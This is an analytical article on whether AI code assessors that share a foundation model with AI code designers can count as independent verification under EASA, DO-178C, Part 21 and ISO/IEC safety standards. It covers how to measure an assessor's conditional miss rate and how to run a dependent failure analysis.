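For AI-based tools "used by approved organisations", EASA wants a domain-specific, risk-based filter to decide whether a tool needs qualification. "Tools whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification," but if an organisation relies on a tool's output in a safety-related activity without that verification, the tool should have qualification "commensurate with the associated risk".

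Software engineers will recognise this from the existing rules on tool qualification. The wider change is for other approved organisations, such as airlines and maintenance companies, which don't work to DO-178C. For software that looks for damage in ultrasonic images, as for an AI code reviewer, the question would be whether somebody checks the work anyway.

When the verifier is an AI, the project has to check whether the designer and the assessor each need qualification. Suppose the AI designer writes the torque code, the AI assessor compares it with the requirement, and no engineer repeats the comparison. The project relies on the assessor's verdict without verifying it, so the assessor needs qualification. If the company qualifies the assessor, it can argue that the assessor now verifies the designer's output and that the designer needs no qualification. Any weakness in the assessor's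 qualification then affects both tools.

Two unqualified AIs can't check each other's work in this way, because the designer AI writes the code but doesn't check the assessor AI's verdict on it. Even if it did, the project would still be relying on an unchecked answer at the end of the chain.

The word "independently" is harder to interpret, because EASA does not define it in the paper. It could mean that the verification must not use the tool under examination. An assessor built on the designer's model would probably not qualify under that reading, because the same model interprets the requirement in both products, though a vendor could reply that they are separate tools. The word could also mean, as in DO-178C, that a different person must be responsible, in which case a second engineer running the same model might qualify. Or EASA could mean failure independence, which would exclude a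 same-model assessor unless the company could show that it catches the designer's errors.

The reading based on failure independence fits the purpose of the exemption best, because EASA can safely accept an unqualified tool only if the check would catch the tool's mistakes rather than repeat them. But this is an inference from the purpose, and an applicant could fairly argue that EASA would have written "dissimilar" or "free of common causes" if it had meant that.

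The word "fully" will also cause trouble, because many teams will neither repeat all of the AI's work nor accept it unread. An engineer might study the timer code closely and skim the rest, or check one requirement in ten. The paper describes the two extremes and leaves the cases in between to the filter. On a strict reading, a one-in-ten check is not full verification, so the tool needs qualification. A risk-based filter might allow sampling for a minor function but not for a flight control.

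The phrase "commensurate with the associated risk" could also lead to stricter treatment than today's rules. Under DO-178C, an AI assessor that only reviews code needs TQL-5 at every software level. If qualification rose with the risk, a reviewer of flight-control code would need more evidence than a reviewer of software for a minor display. EASA has not said whether it intends to change the table or only describe it.

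Elsewhere in the paper, EASA warns that people who operate AI-based systems may trust AI output too much and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The second engineer in the torque project, who signed after reading the AI's clean report, is in much the same position. An applicant who offers such a signature as full verification should expect the authority to be sceptical.

EASA also advises authorities to find out where organisations already use AI in safety-related work, "including within authority processes". The paper does not discuss what could happen if a company drafted and checked its evidence with the same foundation model, and the authority then used that model to read the submission. A different organisation or person would be responsible for each step, but all of them could overlook the same gap. An authority that keeps the inventory EASA recommends could at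 least see that the same model was used at each step.

### Independent checking under EU Part 21

Part 21 is the annex to Regulation (EU) No 748/2012 that governs the approval of aircraft designs and the companies that produce them. It requires an approved design organisation to have two independent functions, in addition to what DO-178C requires for software.

One is an independent check of the showing of compliance, meaning the evidence behind each of the company's statements to EASA that the design meets a requirement. Under EASA's guidance, a person who did not create the compliance data verifies it and signs the documents. This person, whom companies usually call a compliance verification engineer, may work with the people who prepared the data. As in DO-178C, the verifier must not have written the item but does not need to be in a separate department.

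The other is independent system monitoring, which resembles an internal audit. It checks whether staff follow the company's procedures and whether those procedures are adequate.

Neither is likely to find the timer error directly. The compliance verification engineer for the actuator would probably see a summary of the software work stating that the reviews and tests are complete. The auditor would see that the project followed its plan. The monitor has a better chance of raising a problem because it must also ask whether procedures are adequate. An auditor could object to a procedure that lets an AI review code written with the same model, even if everyone followed it.

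AI tools that help with certification documents also raise the question of independence. Suppose a model drafts the compliance document and the verification engineer asks the same model whether anything is missing. A person still signs, so this can satisfy the wording of the independence rules, just as it can for a code review. But the check adds little if the model left out a requirement because it misunderstood when that requirement applies.

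In Issue 02, EASA expects the introduction of AI to affect almost all of a design organisation's processes. It says that processes including independent system monitoring may need new methods, and that the organisation would have to apply for a significant change to its design assurance system before applying for the certification project. EASA wrote this for companies that put AI into their products. A company that wants an AI assessor to take over checks from its engineers would also be changing how it assures its designs, so it would be sensible to ask EASA whether the same procedure applies.

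### The FAA and the draft ED-324/ARP6983

Work in the United States also concentrates on airborne systems. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a final report on research from 2021 to 2024, examines methods for verifying and validating AI in applications such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance. It describes uncertainty about how to use these technologies and certify them with confidence. The report appeared in June 2026, but the research ended in September 2024, so it predates the coding agents that companies now use.

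In its roadmap, the FAA expects AI to generate certification documents. But tools that write or check airborne software still come under DO-178C, with qualification under DO-330. That route makes no special case for learned tools, so an American applicant would apply the same criteria to an AI assessor as to a conventional analyser and settle the difficult points with the agency.

Both regulators are waiting for a joint industry standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE International calls ARP6983. The committee developing it dates from 2019 and has published a statement of concerns and a taxonomy. ED-324 is still a draft. According to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), the committee opened it for comment from August to mid-September 2025.

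Its publication date has moved several times. An older version of the committee's page at EUROCAE gave the end of 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 in slides for an FAA meeting in August 2025. The committee's current page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives 31 December 2026 and still lists the document as a draft. Reports with supporting information and use cases are due in mid-2027, so early users will have to apply the standard without them.

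ED-324 is unlikely to settle the status of an AI assessor. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as covering the development and certification of AI "embedded into aerial vehicle and ground equipment". Its title has also narrowed, from aeronautical products "implementing AI" in the consultation draft to systems and equipment "implemented with Machine Learning" in the current version. The committee's general scope is slightly wider and includes AI "for use with" aeronautical systems, so a later document could cover engineering tools.

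The motor controller in the project as described runs a conventional timer, so ED-324 would be relevant only by analogy. It would be directly relevant if the controller estimated torque with a neural network.

### ISO and IEC

The road vehicle industry already has a published document on AI, ISO/PAS 8800:2024, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. ISO can publish a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard. This one covers AI in the vehicle, so a project using an AI tool to review steering code would still determine a tool confidence level under ISO 26262, whose 2018 edition remains current.

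The draft ISO/IEC 22440, *Functional safety and AI systems*, may prove more important. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from a Linux Foundation project on Linux in safety systems, singles out the draft's Appendix C, on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Judging by its title, this appendix comes closest of all the documents here to addressing when a company may rely on an AI assessor. The workshop treated the subject as unsettled, labeling its slides "work in progress" and ending them with a request for comments and ideas.

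Anyone devising a classification of AI tools will have to decide whether a tool's class can depend on the project's other tools. IEC 61508 currently classifies a tool by its kind alone. If Appendix C keeps that approach, the classification will not take the shared model into account, and it could be considered only when assessing how far the project relies on the tool. Under ISO 26262, classification depends on how likely the rest of the process is to catch a tool's errors, so the shared model would be considered sooner.

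The third edition of IEC 61508, which the 61508 Association expects in early 2027, is also still a draft. Its catalogue entry lists new requirements on independence for "functional safety assurance activities". These could matter more to AI assessors than the clarification about AI, because the present edition sets no general minimum level of independence for code reviewers. If the new term includes verification, an AI assessor that can do a review at SIL 3 today might have to be replaced by a person from another department. If it covers only assessments and audits, little would change for code review.

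### Does any of these texts mention a shared model?

None of them is known to contain a rule for cases where an AI designer and an AI assessor share a foundation model. The September paper doesn't mention such cases. For the drafts, the table lists what the responsible body has announced, and the full texts may change before publication.

| Text | Status in October 2026 | Main subject | On a shared model |
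|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, Concept Paper Issue 02 | Published guidance, not binding | AI in aviation systems; also the training environment | Covers separation of data and of safety monitors |
| EASA, NPA 2025-07 | Draft; comments closed | General framework for trustworthy AI | No mention in EASA's summary |
| EASA, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft; comments closed | Adds more AI techniques and Level 3 | No mention in EASA's announcement |
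| EASA, September 2026 conference paper | Discussion paper | AI in aviation, with one paragraph on tools | No mention |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | AI in aircraft and ground equipment | No mention in EUROCAE's description |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Published specification | AI in road vehicles | Title concerns vehicles |
| ISO/IEC 22440 | Draft | AI and functional safety, with an appendix on AI tools | Appendix title covers AI tools in general |
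| IEC 61508, third edition | Draft | Functional safety in general | No mention in the catalogue entry |

EASA's guidance for AI in products contains two ideas that such a rule could use. Issue 02 requires a company to divide its data into separate sets for training, validation during training, and the final test. The test set has to be independent because a model can do well on examples it has already seen and poorly on new ones. By the same logic, a company shouldn't judge an AI assessor by how it handles textbook errors that were probably in both tools' training data.

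EASA's other idea is a safety monitor. Where a company can't fully explain or assure an AI component, EASA suggests monitoring its output and switching to a conventional backup if something goes wrong. The monitor's safety requirements may include independence from the AI component. For the neural network that estimates torque, the monitor might be a simple calculation from the motor's current and speed. Few engineers would accept a second copy of the same network as the monitor, since it would produce the same wrong estimate from the same input. A similar objection applies to an AI assessor that reviews the designer's code using the same model as the designer. The objection is weaker there because the assessor does a different task and sometimes catches what the designer missed.

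## How could a project show that its AI assessor is independent enough?

A project could run the AI assessor on errors its AI designer has made and report what share the assessor missed. It could also analyze everything the two tools have in common, with an analysis like the one ISO 26262 requires for components. No safety project appears to have published either kind of evidence. The results would depend heavily on how the project sets up the check.

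### What the possible arrangements cost

Having an engineer do the whole review, with the AI as an aid, costs the most. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports that professional developers spent more than 50 hours on 72 reviews of short programs, which is over half an hour each. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), reviews by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cost an average of 12 cents each at high effort, a setting that makes the model work longer before it answers.

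The engineer can serve both purposes of independence by resisting pressure and by reading the requirement differently from the model. This arrangement is also the most likely to count as full and independent verification under the filter EASA proposes for AI tools.

Using another vendor's model for the assessor addresses only shared blind spots, and only partly, because models from different vendors still share many errors. Such an assessor may also be worse at finding faults. In the main experiment in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services and tests for them. Other AI sessions then wrote further tests, and the researchers counted how many of 46 planted faults each set detected. Claude's original tests and those from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each detected 85.1%, while tests from a fresh session of Claude Sonnet 5.5 detected 95.4%.

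That result supports same-model assessors less than it seems to. The experiment used one model from each vendor, so it can't separate the vendor's effect from the model's ability, and GPT-5.5 used only about 70,000 tokens per run against 126,000 for Claude. More importantly, every program Claude wrote was correct, so there were no misreadings for the assessors to share, and the experiment measured how thoroughly they tested.

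A project can also keep the designer's work away from the assessor and give it only the requirements and the names of the functions. In the same experiment, a Claude session that worked this way detected 90.6% of the planted faults, and letting it read the code afterwards raised that to 95.4%. An assessor that starts from the requirements can't copy a mistake from the code or accept the designer's explanation of it. In 91% of runs, the session also raised at least one open question about the specification. For the torque function, it might ask what should happen after two low readings in a row. But an assessor that uses the same model as the designer can still misread the rule about a single low reading, and it eventually has to see the code to do the code review.

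False alarms also make more work for engineers, who have to sort them out. The Claude assessor that worked in both stages produced tests that would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs, even after the researchers corrected a fault in their own test software.

A conventional qualified analyser shares no training with the designer, and the process for qualifying it is familiar. It can check the torque code for overflow, uninitialised variables and breaches of coding rules. It won't detect the timer reset unless an engineer writes the rule as a formal property, such as "one low reading never clears the timer", and uses a tool that can check it. Ghanem describes the weakness of such tools as limited coverage rather than a lack of independence.

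| Arrangement | Main cost | Protection against pressure | Protection against shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer does the full review, AI as an aid | Engineering hours | Good, if the engineer reports elsewhere | Good, if the engineer judges before reading the AI report |
| Assessor on another vendor's model | A second contract and separate evidence | Depends on who controls the tool | Partial |
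| Assessor that starts from the requirements | More computing and more false alarms | Depends on who controls the tool | Good against copying the code, weak against misreading the requirement |
| Conventional qualified analyser | Licence, qualification and formal properties | Depends on who handles the findings | Strong, but only for the properties it checks |

### When people review after an AI

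The engineer's review adds much less if the engineer reads the AI report first. Tufano and colleagues planted 48 problems in six small programs, each written in both Java and Python. The 29 developers reviewed some programs unaided and started others from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4).

The ChatGPT reviews listed 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from them finished with a median of 50%, the same as developers who worked alone. If they had searched as well as the unaided developers, and the problems they missed had been unrelated to the ones ChatGPT missed, they would have found about half of the remaining 58%, for a total of roughly 70%. Instead, they mostly stayed on the lines ChatGPT had mentioned. Their comments covered 371 different lines, against 484 for the unaided developers. They also saved no time, and neither did developers who received a review listing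 every planted problem, because they still had to check each comment.

Most of the planted problems concerned maintainability, not wrong behaviour, and GPT-4 is now old. But newer experiments seem to be scarce. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of AI review agents, still cites a controlled study with the same findings to support its warning against over-trust.

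Radiology offers clearer figures because researchers have simulated the AI and chosen which cases it gets wrong. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once unaided and three times with simulated AI results. The simulated AI wrongly reported the X-rays of four patients with lung cancer as normal. Radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers when they worked alone and between 20.7% and 33.0% when they saw the AI result, depending on how it was presented. These estimates come from only five radiologists and four cancers.

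The same radiologists also went along with the AI's false alarms slightly more often when they believed its results would stay on file (86.0% against 80.5%), as AI review results always do in a certified project.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by an AI's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

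Some newer evidence points the other way. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists act as second readers after either an AI or another radiologist. The second readers' odds of correcting a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI, and they corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reader was the AI or a radiologist (19.1% against 13.6%). The difference came mainly from dismissing the AI's false alarms. For software, the more dangerous mistake is a fault the AI misses, and dismissing false alarms doesn't help an engineer find it.

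The practical remedy is for reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after the reviewers have submitted their comments. Ghanem proposes the same order, and also that companies occasionally hide known errors in the work under review to check whether reviewers still find them. On the torque project, the second engineer would compare the timer with the requirement, write down the result, and only then open the AI report. This gives up the time saving that many companies want from the tool.

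### Measuring the conditional miss rate

A project that wants the AI assessor to replace the engineer needs to know the conditional miss rate, the share of the designer's actual errors that the assessor misses. The measurement could work as follows:

1. Freeze the designer and the assessor, including their versions, instructions and documents.
2. Collect the designer's output at the point where the assessor would normally receive it. An earlier sample would contain a different mix of errors.
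3. Search that output for errors without using the assessor. Engineers can review it in full, run tests whose expected results they worked out from the requirements, and add faults that later turn up on the test bench or in service.
4. Confirm every error against the requirement, using written rules.
5. Run the assessor on the faulty items and on correct ones, and count an error as found only if the assessor names it.

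If the team used errors the assessor had found instead of searching for them separately, the conditional miss rate would always be zero. The correct items are needed because an assessor that rejected everything would also miss no errors.

Planted errors can be a weaker test than real ones, although they let engineers skip the search and know exactly where each error is. People plant errors they can think of, and usually make small changes to correct code. In the torque code, an engineer might change 50 milliseconds to 60, which any assessor that reads the requirement should catch. The designer's actual error came from misreading a sentence, and the code, comments and tests may all match the misreading.

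The choice of planted errors can also determine the result. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one error in each of five short functions, and AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function's subject and the model family. In all five of its reviews of one function, Claude flagged an assumption about sorting but missed the wrong interpolation method and rated the code correct.

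Planted errors are still useful for comparison. Ghanem divides the assessor's miss rate on the designer's own errors by its miss rate on errors from another source. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio indicates that the two tools tend to fail together. With the hypothetical rates of 60% and 10% used earlier for a same-model assessor, the ratio would be 6. The ratio isn't enough to accept an assessor, though, because one that missed 60% of both kinds of error would also have a ratio of 1.

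Shen and colleagues came closest to such a measurement. They took 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a web framework, all of which had passed a benchmark's tests. Stronger tests and a later recheck classed 55 as wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong changes, depending on the model and the effort setting. Opus at high effort accepted the fewest, 25 of the 55, and rejected only 2 of the 35 correct changes. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product puts an AI review before every code submission, so they had little reason to exaggerate the misses. Agents did about as badly in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), another benchmark, where they detected 45.8% and 48.8% of high-severity defects with two GPT-5 models.

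The changes in Shen and colleagues' sample came from many different agents, so the figures describe AI-written errors in general, not a particular pairing of designer and assessor. The requirements were also loose, and for 32 of the 55 wrong changes the original request may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checked. Some of the "misses" may therefore have been sound judgements. A safety project should have fewer such disputes because its low-level requirements are detailed.

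The study also shows how easily a sample can go wrong. The researchers rechecked all 90 labels, because rechecking only those the AI disagreed with would have favoured the AI, and corrected 11. An earlier bug had also made them replace three changes by mistake. When they later ran the reviews on those three, every model accepted all of them at every setting, although two were wrong. A filter that looks harmless can remove the errors an assessor is worst at finding.

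### How many errors are enough?

Suppose the assessor finds every error in the sample. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, finding no misses in 300 cases puts the upper bound on the miss rate at about 1%, and finding none in 60 cases puts it at about 5%. A single miss in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and three misses raise it to about 2.6%. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 reviews and none of the verdicts changed, but with so few reviews, they calculated that up to about 16% of verdicts could still vary between runs.

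If the company in the torque example collected 300 of its designer's errors and the assessor found them all, it could claim a conditional miss rate below about 1%. If the designer errs on 2% of items, fewer than 2 in 10,000 would then contain an undetected error.

The claim depends on the cases being independent. If the designer misread "a single reading below the limit" in 40 timers, those 40 errors are closer to one case than to 40. Running the assessor ten times on one error also adds no cases. If the 300 errors came from only 30 distinct misunderstandings, the bound would be nearer 10%. The assessor can also miss one class of fault more often than the overall figure suggests. If only four of the 300 errors concerned timing and the assessor found all four, its miss rate on timing errors could still be as high as 53%. For this reason, Ghanem recommends reporting results for each class of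 fault, with confidence intervals.

Rejecting a bad assessor takes far less evidence. An assessor with a true miss rate of 60% would find five independent errors in a row only about 1% of the time. So a project can test a same-model assessor on the first few errors its engineers discover, and may learn within a week that it can't rely on that assessor.

### A dependent failure analysis of designer and assessor

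Measurement covers only errors like those in the sample. A dependent failure analysis also considers errors that haven't happened yet. Engineers could extend it from components to an AI designer and an AI assessor by listing what the two share, describing a plausible error that each shared element could cause, and either removing the element or showing that another check would catch the error.

For the torque project, the analysis might start like this:

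| Shared cause | How it could hide the timer error | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Both tools misread the rule about a single low reading | An engineer works out the expected test results |
| Training data | Both tools learned from public code in which one normal reading resets a timer | Include rules that depart from common practice in the measurement |
| Instructions | A shared template tells both tools to treat a normal reading as the end of a fault | Different people write the instructions for each tool |
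| Project documents | Both tools receive an old version of the requirement without the noise rule | An engineer checks what each tool received |
| Vendor updates | A new model version changes both tools, and the earlier measurement no longer applies | Keep the version fixed, and measure again after any change |

Changing the vendor removes the first cause and makes simultaneous updates less likely, but the instructions and documents stay the same and the training data probably overlaps. Fixing the documents and instructions is cheaper than a second contract, and a project should do it even if it keeps one model. Seres similarly recommends selecting the project data for each AI task and verifying the selection, because models lose track of key information when they receive too much.

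Training data is the hardest cause to examine, but its influence can sometimes be detected. Shen and colleagues asked Opus to write the official fixes for the Django problems from the problem descriptions alone, and it reproduced 67% of the changed lines that the descriptions did not contain. It had probably seen many of these fixes in training. In reviews where the model appeared to rely on remembered fixes, it accepted 71% of the wrong changes, compared with 46% in other reviews. The difference could also be explained by harder problems, and a Claude model judged which reviews relied on memory.

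Ghanem has proposed something close to this analysis. He lists six things that two AI roles can share: training data, model lineage, the vendor's training procedure, tools and context, the verification method, and the standard used to judge the work. For most of them he suggests a test, such as comparing miss rates or auditing configurations. His paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. Nogueira and colleagues claim the first methodology for assessing failure independence in code written by language models, but it compares programs with each other, not a designer with its assessor. Nobody appears to have published a dependent failure analysis of an AI designer and an AI assessor under ISO 26262.

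### Cost, secrecy and the missing human baseline

All this may cost more than the assessor saves. If the designer errs on 2% of items, a company needs about 15,000 items to collect 300 errors, and it has to check all 15,000 by other means. Computing is cheap by comparison. Shen and colleagues spent about $51 on the models for their whole experiment, but they needed three people to check the labels of 90 changes.

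Companies also adopt these tools to save reviewers' time. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), one mid-sized company ordered its developers to double their output with AI, the review load rose to match, and AI review largely replaced human review.

The measurement is costly, but companies that keep a full human review and use the AI as an aid don't need it. A company that can't afford to find its designer's errors by other means can't know how many the assessor misses, so it has no good grounds for relying on the assessor alone. Larger suppliers could pool errors from several projects if all of them used the same version of the designer, but frequent updates would make that difficult.

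Vendors rarely disclose their training data, and some don't reveal how one model descends from another. This is a bigger problem for the dependent failure analysis than for the measurement, because a company can count misses without knowing any of it. In the analysis, the company should treat anything a vendor won't disclose as shared. That is harsh on two vendors whose data differs, but they can supply evidence of the difference.

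The most serious objection is the lack of a human baseline. Engineers miss errors too, and nobody appears to have measured how many of an AI designer's errors they miss in safety software. An assessor that misses 20% of errors might be much better than the colleague it replaces. *Evaluation of an AI-aided Document Framework for Certification* (Stoppa, Katabathula and Frank, 2025) also found no dedicated open-source measures for language models in aviation. Human judgement is itself an inconsistent standard. When three expert developers independently labelled 60 AI reviews for *CR-Bench-v2*, agreement between pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.75.

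Figures from medicine suggest that people can do badly on this measure. In the breast-screening experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers missed 32 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed (62%), but only 13 of the 316 that the first reader had found. The second readers saw the first reader's markings, so the 62% reflects both hard cases and the influence of a wrong first opinion. Even so, a rule that accepted only assessors with a miss rate below 1% might require far more than any human pair achieves.

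A company can measure its own baseline by giving engineers some of the same faulty items, mixed into their ordinary reviews and without the AI report. Thirty errors would be enough for a rough comparison. If the engineers missed 12 of the 30 and the assessor missed 3, the company could use that result to argue its case to its authority. The opposite result would be a reason to keep engineers doing the reviews.
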